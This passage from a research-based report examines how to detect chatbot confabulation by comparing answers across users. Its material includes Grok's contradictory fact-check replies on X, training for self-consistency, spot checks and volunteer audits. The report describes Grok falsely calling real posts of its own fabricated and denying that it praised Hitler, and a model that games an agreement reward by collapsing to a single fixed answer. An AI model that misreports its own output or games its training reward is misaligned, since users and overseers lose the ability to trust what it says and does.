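Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between them. Liu's estimate of the correlation for repeated answers from a single model was much higher, at 0.68. At that correlation, ten users of one chatbot count as about 1.4 independent judges, and a million users count as fewer than 1.5, because the formula's result can never exceed 1/ρ.

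This limits what agreement can prove, but it doesn't weaken a contradiction. Correlation only makes contradictions rarer.

Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with written reasoning turned on and off, leaving everything else about each model the same. With reasoning, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On the science test GPQA Diamond, for example, the chance rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. The models also made fewer errors, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. Users would be better off with reasoning turned on, but comparing answers would reveal fewer of the remaining mistakes.

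### Training away the disagreement

A company embarrassed by contradictions could train its chatbot to give every user the same answer. Suppose that in the bridge example, with its 40/30/20/10 split, each year's chance of being right equals the chance that the chatbot gives it. A user then gets the right year 30% of the time, which is also the chance that two users agree. Training the chatbot to always give its most common answer would raise accuracy to 40%. But five users comparing answers would no longer see the disagreement they used to see 99% of the time, so comparing answers would not reveal any of the remaining errors.

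Rewarding agreement directly during training has had mixed effects on accuracy. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a math-focused language model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. On two of three sets of training problems, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. On the third, accuracy on new problems rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as agreement suddenly jumped. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports failures under prolonged training in all but one of the models tested.

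Rewarding a model for giving its own most common answer can improve it, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each training step combines many problems, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. When the most common answers are wrong for unrelated reasons, their effects largely cancel out, while the correct ones push the model towards the same general skills. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards left the direction of training unchanged, but reversing the same share according to a common rule, such as penalising the longest correct answers, changed it.

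Wilson and colleagues therefore expect the method to fail where errors have something in common, as popular misconceptions do. It would probably also do little for arbitrary facts, because learning when one bridge opened does not help a model date another. For such facts, training for agreement would make the chatbot settle on a guess without adding to its knowledge.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, tracked a model's answers to individual multiple-choice questions during such training. They counted a question as decided once the model gave one option a probability of 95%. On hard questions, that option was often wrong. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, the answer did not later change on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

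Chance early in training can determine which answer wins. In one simulated case with two close leaders, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. A wrong answer that wins this way is still arbitrary, because another training run might have produced a different one. But every user of the finished chatbot gets the same answer, so the confabulation becomes a consistent error. Users could expose it only by comparing versions of the model from different training runs.

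Developers can prevent the collapse by adding a reward bonus for variety. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) calculates how large this bonus must be. In one set of tests, every run collapsed when the bonus was 20% below the calculated threshold, and none did when it was 18% to 25% above.

All these experiments used fairly small open models, mostly on mathematics or multiple-choice questions, so they do not show that any company's chatbot has stopped disagreeing with itself in this way. But they give operators a reason not to train on the same comparisons they use to find errors. The GPT-4 forecasts suggest that other checks would keep working, since the prompt that fixed one kind of inconsistency did not fix the others.

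### Random spot checks

Checking a few answers against trusted sources can measure the errors that comparison misses. In the grading example, a teacher could mark some essays at random, reward students whose grades match the teacher's and give everyone else a fixed reward. Gao and colleagues prove that enough of these checks make honest grading each student's best choice, whatever the others do, and that this takes fewer checks than a scheme that combines checks with peer prediction. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the theorem assumes peer prediction doesn't help, but accepts that shared signals that take little effort to get could be a serious problem for peer prediction.

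The most useful chatbot answers to check are the unanimous ones, because comparing them doesn't reveal how many are wrong. If experts check 299 unanimous answers, chosen at random, and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all unanimous answers are wrong. If they check 100 and find four errors, the true error rate probably lies between 1% and 10%. The number of checks required is the same for ten thousand unanimous answers as for ten million, so the method remains practical as use of the chatbot grows.

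Known answers can also help with other methods. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small set of problems with known answers was enough to decide when to stop training, before accuracy collapsed. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose how to combine judges' votes, because the best rule depends on whether most judges share an error or only a small group does.

Spot checks require questions that someone can answer, even if slowly and at great expense. If experts can check only the easier questions, the error rate they find will probably understate the rate for the rest. For example, a chatbot may be right about every bridge with an encyclopedia entry and still guess about the others. Forecasts partly avoid this problem because the answers eventually become known. An operator could record unanimous forecasts now and count the errors later, but by then users will already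 have acted on the forecasts.

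## What Grok's public replies on X show

X publishes the answers that different users receive to the same question, which most chatbot companies keep private. Since March 2025, anyone on X has been able to tag Grok under a post, often with the words "@grok is this true?", and get a public reply. When a post spreads widely, hundreds of people may ask about it within hours. Researchers can compare the answers without replaying the questions or having access to company logs.

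RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, counted an average of 1.27 million mentions of Grok a day on X. The number rose to 1.8 million on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran. On 5 March, Musk encouraged users to have Grok "fact check and ask questions about any post".

### 312 replies about one fake video

The most detailed comparison comes from an earlier conflict, the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. In *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online deception, examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts about the war. Nearly half of them concerned misinformation and verification.

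One AI-generated video of a wrecked airport reached 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged others to check it with Grok. He tagged Grok himself, which called the video "likely fabricated". Users kept tagging Grok about the video, 353 times in all, and it replied 312 times.

The replies contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Some denied that the airport had been destroyed, and others said that strikes had damaged it. Some attributed the damage to a missile that the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had fired at Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion Airport on 4 May. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Replies also quoted the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" as text in the video, although its only text was "Tel Aviv", in Arabic.

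Later that day a Community Note appeared under the post. Community Notes are short corrections that X users write, and X displays one only if raters who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful. Before the note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Another 3% confirmed damage but placed it at a different airport.

If the replies were independent and the 69% that did not confirm damage in Tel Aviv all meant the same thing, the semantic entropy would be 0.89 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two groups. Two users would have a 43% chance of getting different answers (2 × 0.31 × 0.69), and five users would have an 84% chance of not all getting the same answer (1 − 0.31⁵ − 0.69⁵). Counting the 3% as a third group raises the entropy to 1.07 bits and the two-user figure to 47%. The true spread was probably wider, because the remaining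 replies included several incompatible explanations.

The 31/69 split alone implies that at least 31% of the replies were wrong. Because the video was fake, at least 34% were wrong, so the 31% minimum was a good estimate in this case.

DFRLab also found that Grok contradicted itself about who ran certain accounts. Grok called the account Daily Iran Military "the official account of Iran's military" in one reply and "not the official Iranian military account" in another. X described it as a commentary account, but its blue checkmark, which anyone can buy, may have confused people.

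Grok's answers were much more consistent about a rumour that Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. The post spreading the rumour had over four million views, and its author had previously published the same claim as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab read more than 170 of Grok's replies and found that it consistently replied that it could not verify the claim. If the replies were independent, 170 matching answers imply with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of replies would have differed.

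The two cases fit the idea that made-up answers vary. Grok invented details about a video it could not interpret, and those details differed between replies. It mostly abstained when asked about the general, which involves no invention. Comparing the cases doesn't test whether known facts produce consistent answers, because Grok never claimed to know where Qaani was.

### When every reply uses the same source

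The Community Note made Grok's answers more accurate and more alike. The earliest screenshot of the note is from 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began citing the note at 2:40. Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, but still treated the footage as real in some replies.

Those 67 replies add almost no evidence beyond the note. They agree because they repeat one source, and they would presumably have agreed even if that source had been wrong. Something like this may have happened with footage MSNBC broadcast of an October 2025 protest. Grok told users that the footage was from 2017, and took two days to correct itself. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* suggests that Grok relied too heavily on Community Notes. AI programs now write some of these notes, and Columbia Journalism Review found many errors in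 the AI-written ones, including a note that placed the end of Trump's presidency in January 2021.

Accurate sources can also lead a chatbot to repeat the same error across replies. DFRLab describes another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after an Iranian strike. In several replies, Grok described the video as real and cited reports from CNN, CBS News and Newsweek. The reports covered real strikes but were not evidence that this video showed one. Users who compared those replies would have seen that they agreed and cited reputable sources.

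Published fact-checks can have the same effect as Community Notes, so the timing of a test matters. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began questioning Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing each article. A reporter writes a neutral question that a reader might ask. Asking before publication shows how the models answer when they cannot repeat Full Fact's verdict. Full Fact found multiple errors in their answers.

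### Chance, time and the rest of the thread

The 0.89 bits reflect both context and chance. DFRLab compared similar but not identical prompts, and nobody asked Grok each user's question again in the same thread. Replies that conflict within a minute are good evidence of chance, because the news can hardly have changed. But differences in wording could also explain the conflict, since one user may have asked whether the video was fake and another whether the airport was badly damaged.

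Over longer periods, the sources Grok finds can change. In early 2026 it gave three origins for a video said to show the aftermath of an attack on a school in Minab, Iran. According to BOOM, it first linked the video to an earlier tragedy in Pakistan, then to a 2021 attack in Kabul. Later, on 1 March, it told some users that the video was recent and came from the Iranian school. A video has only one origin, so at least two of these answers were false. But Grok repeated the Kabul story in several replies, so people who compared answers at that point could have found them consistent. Only someone who collected replies over about a day would have seen the contradiction.

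The language a user writes in may also cause answers to differ. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes an AI-generated video from the same war. It shows people pledging allegiance to a cardboard figure of Mojtaba Khamenei, a son of Iran's Supreme Leader. Grok called the video fabricated in some replies and treated it as real in others. ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom for Iranians, also found that users who asked about the same video in different languages sometimes got different answers.

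Grok's answer can also depend on the thread in which a user asks. In July 2025, after Grok had posted hateful content, xAI blamed several lines in the bot's instructions, including one to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The company said these lines led Grok to reinforce leanings that users had already introduced in the same thread.

This dependence can distort a comparison in either direction. Two people who ask in the same part of a thread may get matching answers because Grok's input included the same comments, perhaps even its own earlier reply. If one person asks in a hostile part of the thread and the other in a friendly part, they may get opposite answers even if Grok would have answered each of them the same way every time. The 43% applies to two users picked at random from everyone who asked before the note. Friends who found the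 video through the same comment would probably have received conflicting answers less often.

### Grok, Perplexity and professional fact-checkers

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examines English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival chatbot that X users can also tag. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots between February and September 2025. The paper's latest version, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 of them, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), a study of similar questions.

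For that version, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. In the February version, which used 100 posts, the figures were 54.5% and 64.0%, and Grok seemed clearly worse than a human. With the larger sample, the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

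Neither figure is an error rate. If a reader treated one fact-checker's ratings as correct, the other two would count as wrong on about four posts in ten. Some of those disagreements are probably over whether a claim is false or uncertain, as with the labels in the Lenz studies, so opposite verdicts are more informative.

In the February version, Renault and colleagues report that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. At least one bot must have been wrong about each of those posts, so their average error rate was at least 6.8%. On the remaining third or so, the ratings differed less sharply and both may have been defensible.

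The answer a user happens to receive can affect what they believe. In an experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, Renault and colleagues found that reading the bots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies.

#### The bot on X and the model behind it

Programmers can also send Grok questions from their own software through an API. In the February version of the paper, Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often through the API than as a bot on X. Its agreement with them through the API did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

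This gap has several possible causes. The bot on X reads the surrounding thread and follows xAI's instructions about style, while someone using the API supplies the instructions and usually leaves out the thread. The bot also answers within minutes, often before any reliable reporting exists. A researcher who asks the API the same question months later may be using a newer model, or one that can find articles published since. The gap may also be smaller than it first appeared, because in the larger sample the bot came close to the fact-checkers' level.

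Whatever its cause, the gap matters for replay. Public replies are messier than API answers, but they are what users read. A researcher who can't collect enough of them might instead put the same question to the API a hundred times. That would measure how much the model's answers vary under the researcher's own instructions, but it could miss errors that the thread or xAI's instructions caused on X.

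### How often ordinary posts get opposite verdicts

DFRLab chose the airport video because so many people had asked about it. Wack and Warren instead took a random 10% of the posts from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and included phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". After excluding deleted posts and replies within conversations, they had 36,675 questions about 29,294 posts. The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 classified each of Grok's answers as true, false, mixed or declined.

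Grok gave at least one true or false verdict on 19,042 posts. Wack and Warren mainly wanted to know how many of the posts that people question are accurate, and Grok judged 51.4% of them true. They checked that figure by recalculating it without the posts that had received conflicting verdicts, which left 18,809. Grok had therefore called 233 posts (1.2%) both true and false.

That percentage is misleadingly low because most posts had only one verdict in the sample and could not show a conflict. There were 23,572 verdicts, 4,530 more than the number of posts, so at most 4,530 posts had two or more verdicts, and at least 5.1% of those posts had a conflict.

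However, some of the conflicts may exist only because Claude misread replies. Claude and two human coders each classified the same 100 replies. Among replies that Claude and the coder both marked true or false, Claude disagreed with one coder on 2 of 68 and with the other on 3 of 66. If 4,530 posts had two verdicts each and Claude misread 3% of the verdicts, the errors would create about 270 apparent conflicts, more than the 233 in the data.

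Opposite verdicts therefore seem to be uncommon for ordinary posts, and far rarer than for the airport video. Several things could explain the difference. Grok had changed since then, and most of the questions were about written claims, many of which were probably easy to look up. Only 5% of answered questions were about whether images or videos were authentic. Leaving out mixed verdicts, which Grok gave on 20% of the posts it answered, also hides milder disagreements.

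A 10% sample is poorly suited to finding contradictions. If a post received five replies, the chance that the sample includes at least two of them is 8%, and with 20 replies it is 61%. Measuring disagreement properly requires every reply to a post, which few researchers can get.

### Community Notes as an outside check

Someone who finds a contradiction needs another source to tell which answer is wrong. Community Notes could serve this purpose on X, but they cover few of the posts that people ask Grok about. In Wack and Warren's sample, 84.4% of posts had no note, and only 3.3% had one that X displayed.

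Displayed notes also tend to arrive late. Half of them appeared more than 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which typically answered in about a minute. In 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, also found that someone had asked Grok before the note appeared on 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a displayed note. Until a note appears, comparing Grok's answers may be the only quick warning, though finding them takes some effort.

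A displayed note can refute a post but not confirm it, because X never displays the notes in which contributors call a post accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes about the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Grok judged about half of these posts true, and no displayed note could have confirmed those answers.

A note that conflicts with Grok's verdict can expose an error that Grok's replies might all share. X displayed 171 notes on posts that Grok had judged true. By Claude's classification, 98 of these notes contradicted the post's central claim, so either Grok or the note was wrong. Most of the others objected to the framing, added context or corrected a detail, and were compatible with Grok's verdict.

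Grok may also be reducing the supply of notes. In a working paper reported by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared activity after Grok's launch with the earlier trend. They found that the numbers of note requests, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after the launch. Renault and colleagues also observed fewer proposed notes but caution that they can't show Grok was the cause. If people turn to Grok instead of writing notes, its replies will have fewer independent corrections to draw on.

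### A public tracker that leaves out the split

Grok's replies are public, but hardly anyone sees more than one of them. Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply had 44 views and no likes, and that 76.8% of users had asked Grok only once. Users can't learn that others were told something different until someone collects the replies.

In March 2026, Indicator launched a dashboard that does part of this work. Mantzarlis (2026) describes it in *Who gets Grokked the most?* as a way to explore viral misinformation. The dashboard uses the method of Renault and colleagues to list the posts that attracted the most English-language fact-checking requests. For each post, it shows the number of requests, the median Grok reply and any Community Notes that X users have proposed or X has displayed.

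The median reply is the middle one in order of time, so if 60% of replies confirm a claim and 40% deny it, there is a substantial chance that the reply on display comes from the minority. The tracker also gives each post an overall rating based on the majority of replies. A 60/40 split can therefore get the same rating as a unanimous verdict, even though only the split is a sign of possible confabulation. Since the tracker already classifies every reply to produce the rating, showing the percentage that confirm and deny the claim would take little extra work.

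Mantzarlis treats the number of questions as a signal in itself, because a post that many people ask about may contain misinformation or an important claim. The evidence for this is mixed. In Wack and Warren's data, posts that Grok rated false attracted more questions than those it rated true. But Bobek and colleagues found that, after accounting for likes, replies and other features, the number of questions to Grok did not predict whether a post would get a displayed note.

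### Whether divided replies predict wrong ones

None of these studies tests whether Grok is wrong more often about posts on which its replies are more divided. DFRLab measured how divided the replies were about one video, and Renault and colleagues measured accuracy for many posts. A proper test would measure both for the same large set of posts.

A test could start with posts that received at least ten replies from Grok within an hour, before any Community Note appeared. Researchers would calculate the share of replies that differ from Grok's most common answer, and fact-checkers would rate each post without seeing Grok's answers. The AUROC would show how well that share distinguishes posts that the most common answer got wrong from those it got right. Because fact-checkers often disagree, the test should focus on posts they all rate the same way. It should also compare posts with similar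 numbers of replies, since a post with more replies is more likely to have at least one that differs.

Renault and colleagues already have much of what this requires, because their data cover all the English-language requests they could identify and include professional ratings for 188 posts. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok, could supply further cases. The result is hard to predict. The airport video suggests a strong link between disagreement and error, but Grok's repeated errors about photographs from Gaza, which the German broadcaster DW also documented, suggest a weaker one. If such errors are common, many of the worst answers will come from posts with little disagreement.

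Even a strong result would apply only to the questions people choose to ask in public. Users pick posts they doubt, posts that are spreading quickly or posts they want to mock. Claude classified 24.4% of the messages in Wack and Warren's sample as rhetorical or as having no real question. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Few people would ask about their own symptoms or a dispute with their landlord under a stranger's post, so replies on X reveal little about how often a chatbot confabulates on such subjects.

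Grok's replies are hard to collect. X limits how many results an API search returns, so Bobek and colleagues ran a separate search for each minute of nearly three months. They collected 452,045 posts by Grok, but only 169,137 exchanges were usable, partly because users had deleted posts or restricted their accounts. Wack and Warren obtained their questions through Sprinklr, a commercial monitoring service. When they retrieved the posts that users had asked about, in August 2026, 11.5% were no longer available. Their public data release contains identifiers rather than text, so anyone who wants to compare the wording of Grok's replies must download them from X again.

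Fewer replies may also now be available to compare when comparison would be most useful. According to Wack and Warren, X now restricts Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high. Demand is likely to be highest during wars and other breaking news, when many people ask about the same video and reliable reports are scarce.

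## Audits by volunteers and ordinary users

Most chatbots, unlike Grok on X, answer in private, so outsiders can compare the answers only if users share them. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), drawing on earlier research, defines an algorithm audit as putting many inputs to a system and using the outputs to work out how it behaves and what effects it may have. In a user audit, the system's users supply the evidence. A user audit can be an everyday audit, in which users report problems they happen to notice, or a coordinated test, in which organisers recruit them to ask the same thing at the same time.

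### Everyday audits

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied cases such as the automatic photo cropping on Twitter (now X). A researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's preview showed only the researcher. Other users tested their own pictures and posted evidence for and against racial bias. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it but had missed the problem. Shen and colleagues contrast such cases, in which users decide for themselves what to investigate, with crowdsourced audits, in which researchers hire people to carry out set tasks.

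Unlike a badly cropped picture, where anyone can see that a person is missing, an invented date looks like any other, so the user who receives it has no reason to report it. Reporting tools don't solve this problem.

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website for finding bias in Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. Over three weeks, 45 students submitted 164 reports. In 74% of the reports, they compared the images from different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the images for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Comparison helped the students notice problems, but each student compared their own results for different prompts rather than different people's results for the same prompt.

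AI developers told Deng and colleagues that they have no answer key for such reports and must rely on other people's judgement. The researchers therefore asked 84 crowd workers whether they could understand why the person reporting an image found it harmful. On average, about 80% agreed that they could. This is a reasonable check on a report of harm, but it wouldn't work for checking a date, because crowd workers might find an invented date plausible.

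*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected reports on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. For two weeks, 26 students used a browser extension to describe what they had wanted from a conversation and how it had gone, rate it from 1 to 5, and attach a link to it. They submitted 206 reports, 194 of which had a usable transcript. The average rating was 4.19, yet 45 of the conversations (about 23%) had failed in some way.

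Only seven of the 45 failures were factual errors, and these made up 3.6% of all the conversations. The most common problem was that ChatGPT misunderstood the request, which happened in 15 cases. Ojewale and colleagues regard seven as a minimum, because they counted a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated one. A student who believed an invented fact would have reported a success. Even when students noticed a factual error, they rated the conversation higher on average (3.57) than when ChatGPT misunderstood the request (2.80).

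AI can take over some of the work of auditing, but this creates problems. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 students try to make a shopping chatbot fail, with and without AI assistants that suggested messages, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The average success rate rose from 4.0% without the assistants to 14.2% with them. But the students submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. One assistant flagged 275 of the 310 attempts as failures, although Park and colleagues counted only 51 as successful attacks. The students chose the same failure category as the assistant in 264 of the 275 cases.

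If one AI system drafts everyone's reports, many matching reports may amount to little more than one opinion. The assistants and the shopping chatbot all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, so the assistants could also easily miss a consistent error.

None of the three tools compares different users' answers to the same question. WeAudit displays the topics that other people have been investigating. Park and colleagues' dashboard groups reports by type of attack, type of failure and product. One of the suggested attacks is to send the chatbot two requests that differ only in a detail about the customer, but its purpose is to find discrimination. MonitrLLM already stores full transcripts from many users, so its operators could add a program that matches questions and looks for contradictory answers. The program could find errors that no student had noticed, if at least two students had asked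 the same question.

### Few matches and many oddities

Small collections of conversations seldom contain the same question from two people. Suppose any two conversations have a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing a factual question. The 194 conversations form 18,721 pairs, so the chance of at least one match is about 17%. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of conversations, so a collection 100 times as large would contain about 1,900 matching pairs. Everyday audits therefore need very many participants for comparison to be useful.

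Matches would also be most common for popular questions, such as celebrities' birthdays, which chatbots usually answer correctly. Breaking news is an exception, as Grok's replies about the airport video showed.

People are more likely to post a chatbot's answer to a shared question if the answer is strange. Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question and 1% get a bizarre answer. If a fifth of those 100 people post it, and only one in 1,000 of the others posts theirs, there will be 20 bizarre answers online and about ten ordinary ones. Someone who collected the posts would be right that the chatbot gives contradictory answers, but would estimate that it gives a bizarre one two thirds of the time instead of 1%.

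*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) examines four well-known audits on Twitter, in which a burst of activity was followed by a long period with few posts. Some users contributed new material, while others mainly passed it on. Most posted only once, which in a chatbot audit would not be enough to tell whether answers differed by chance or because of context.

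Ojewale and colleagues suggest that their extension could also record a random share of conversations, with users' permission. That would give a fairer estimate of how often conversations fail, but users would not ask many more matching questions unless somebody told them what to ask.

### 437 shoppers and the same groceries

The best model for a coordinated test is an investigation of grocery prices. In September 2025, three American organisations examined whether the delivery service Instacart charged people different prices for the same goods. The economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union recruited 437 volunteers for five tests, at three Safeway and two Target stores.

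Four of the tests took place on video calls. Researchers told the volunteers which store to select and helped them find 18 to 20 specific items. The volunteers all filled a basket at the same time, took screenshots of the prices and left without buying anything. They also completed a survey about themselves. For the fifth test, volunteers did the same in a conference room in Washington, D.C., about a mile from the store. The results were indistinguishable from those of the video calls, so the volunteers' locations probably didn't explain the price differences.

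Seventy-four percent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and up to 23% above it. A dozen eggs at one Safeway had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw a box of crackers priced at $4.89, 22% saw $4.69, 8% saw $4.31 and 8% saw $3.99. Two random shoppers would therefore have seen different prices 55% of the time, by the same calculation as for the years in the bridge example.

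The prices also followed a pattern that no shopper could have seen alone. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly every shopper fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. About a quarter of shoppers saw the lowest total, $81.24, and 5% saw the highest, $86.78.

The researchers could use data from only 193 people, or 44% of the volunteers. Some people were unwilling to open an account. Others chose the wrong store, picked the wrong size of cereal box or left items out of their screenshots. Anyone planning a similar test should expect to lose many participants, even with staff on hand to help.

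### A proven difference with a disputed cause

The organisations published their findings on 9 December 2025. Members of Congress then wrote to Instacart and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and on 22 December Instacart announced that it was ending all tests of item prices, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart had offered these tests to retailers since 2023, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Retailers and food brands may still test different discounts on different customers.

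Instacart did not deny that the prices varied. It said the differences came from randomised A/B tests and that neither it nor its retail partners used personal information to set item prices. The volunteers' data are consistent with that. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners found no statistically meaningful link between prices and age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart, although they had no shopping histories for the Safeway tests. But they could have found the same result if prices were based on something the survey did not cover.

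The organisers remained sceptical. Gardner and Gedye (2026), in *Same Cart, Different Price*, point to patents that describe using purchase history, age, gender and income. Instacart explained that patents use deliberately broad language to keep options open. A patent is evidence of what a company might do, but it doesn't establish what Instacart did in September 2025. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, notes that the test did not establish that personal data caused the differences. In October 2026 the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies to explain how they set prices, and it can ask a court to enforce the orders. The volunteers had proved within an hour that prices differed, but finding the cause may require records that only the company has.

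The two sides also disagreed about how much the price differences cost shoppers. The organisers estimated that a family of four could pay about $1,200 more a year, roughly 7% of its grocery spending. Instacart objected that the estimate treated short random tests as a permanent surcharge. Price variation does not by itself measure harm, and if the prices really were random, the objection is a good one because a family would sometimes get the lower price.

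Contradictory chatbot answers are stronger evidence than different prices in one respect, because contradictory dates prove an error whatever caused them, while Instacart could charge two people different amounts without making a false statement to either. But price differences are easier to fix. Instacart's promise that families shopping for the same items at the same store and time would see the same prices settled the complaint, whereas a chatbot could give every user the same date and still be wrong.

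### The same test with a chatbot

Most of the Instacart protocol carries over to factual questions. The main addition is that each volunteer asks every question twice.

| | Instacart test | Chatbot test |
|---|---|---|
| What everyone requests | The same 18 to 20 items | The same 20 factual questions, word for word |
| What organisers hold fixed | Store and time | Chatbot, model, search setting and time |
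| Observations per person | One price for each item | Two answers to each question, in separate new conversations |
| Evidence | Screenshots | Links to the conversations |
| Survey | Demographics and, at some stores, shopping history | Location, language, subscription and stored notes |

The questions should have one correct answer for everyone, such as the year a little-known bridge opened. Volunteers should stop the chatbot from saving new notes during the test. The organisers then group the answers by meaning and compare how often the two answers given to the same volunteer differ with how often answers given to different volunteers differ. If answers differ much more often between volunteers, the cause is probably a difference between the users or their accounts rather than chance.

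*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) advises auditors to choose the number of repeats according to how much the answers vary. It also recommends a power analysis, which calculates how many observations are needed to detect an effect of a given size. For example, it takes 299 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that 1% of users get. If 44% of volunteers return usable data, as in the Instacart test, organisers would need to recruit about 680 people to get 299 usable answers, one per person. They could recruit fewer people by collecting two answers from each, provided that the differences between answers come from chance.

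Software could reduce the losses. In *What did you see?* (2018), a browser plug-in ran 16 Google searches at six fixed times a day if the volunteer's browser was open. It ran each search twice and sent the results to the researchers automatically, so nobody could select the wrong item or forget a screenshot. But there were enough searches to visibly raise Google's own statistics for some of the terms. A large test of a chatbot might also affect what it measures, for instance if the company reuses stored answers to frequent questions.

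Fishkin and O'Donnell had 600 volunteers give chatbots fixed prompts, but the prompts only asked for recommendations. For factual questions, it would be much cheaper to have one researcher send the same prompts repeatedly. Volunteers are worth the expense if the aim is to learn what chatbots tell people who use their own accounts, with their own stored notes and settings.

A coordinated test covers only the questions its organisers think of, the weakness Shen and colleagues see in all centrally organised audits. Everyday users could help by submitting questions that produced suspicious answers. Volunteers could then ask those questions under controlled conditions. The organisers would have to leave the original answers out of their estimate, because users submitted them for being suspicious.

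### Forged transcripts

Anyone can change the text of a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot of the result. One forged answer is enough to create a contradiction, even if the chatbot has told every real user the same thing. A rival company, a political campaign, or a person who just wants attention might have reason to forge one.

A chatbot can't settle whether a screenshot of its output is authentic. In July 2025, Grok said that President Trump's budget cuts had contributed to the deaths in the Texas floods. When users objected, it replied that the screenshot of its post was fabricated. Days later, Grok denied having praised Hitler and said that it could not "confirm or deny" making the statements, according to CNBC's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot denies that it praised Hitler* (2025). The posts were real, and CBS News reported that the team behind Grok had deleted several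 of them. Such a denial is no better than a guess, because one instance of a chatbot normally has no access to what another instance wrote.

Forgery was not a serious concern in the Instacart test. Many strangers reported identical prices for a whole basket, which they could hardly have invented separately, and Instacart confirmed that it had been running price tests. Agreement can also support a chatbot's less common answers. If 20 of 200 volunteers independently report being told that a bridge opened in 1952, forgery is unlikely. But a model that is guessing may give each user a different date, and a real answer that only one person received looks like a forged one.

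Repeating a question to the chatbot can partly check whether a user's reported answer is real. If the chatbot gives an answer 10% of the time, asking 29 times gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An answer that never reappears may be forged, but the company may also have updated the model, or the answer may have depended on the user's stored notes.

### Share links and cryptographic proofs

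A share link is better evidence than a screenshot because it leads to a copy of the conversation on the chatbot company's own website, where the user cannot edit the chatbot's words. Ojewale and colleagues used these links to retrieve the transcripts for their study, but had to exclude 12 of the 206 reports because the links had stopped working. Saving a copy as soon as a report arrives would prevent such losses, though other people would then have to trust whoever saved it. Share links can also expose private conversations to strangers.

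An authentic conversation can still mislead readers. The user may have given the chatbot personal instructions that the shared page does not display. They may also have asked the same question many times and shared only the strangest answer, which readers might take for a typical one. Someone who asks a question 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing, at least once, an answer that the chatbot gives 1% of the time.

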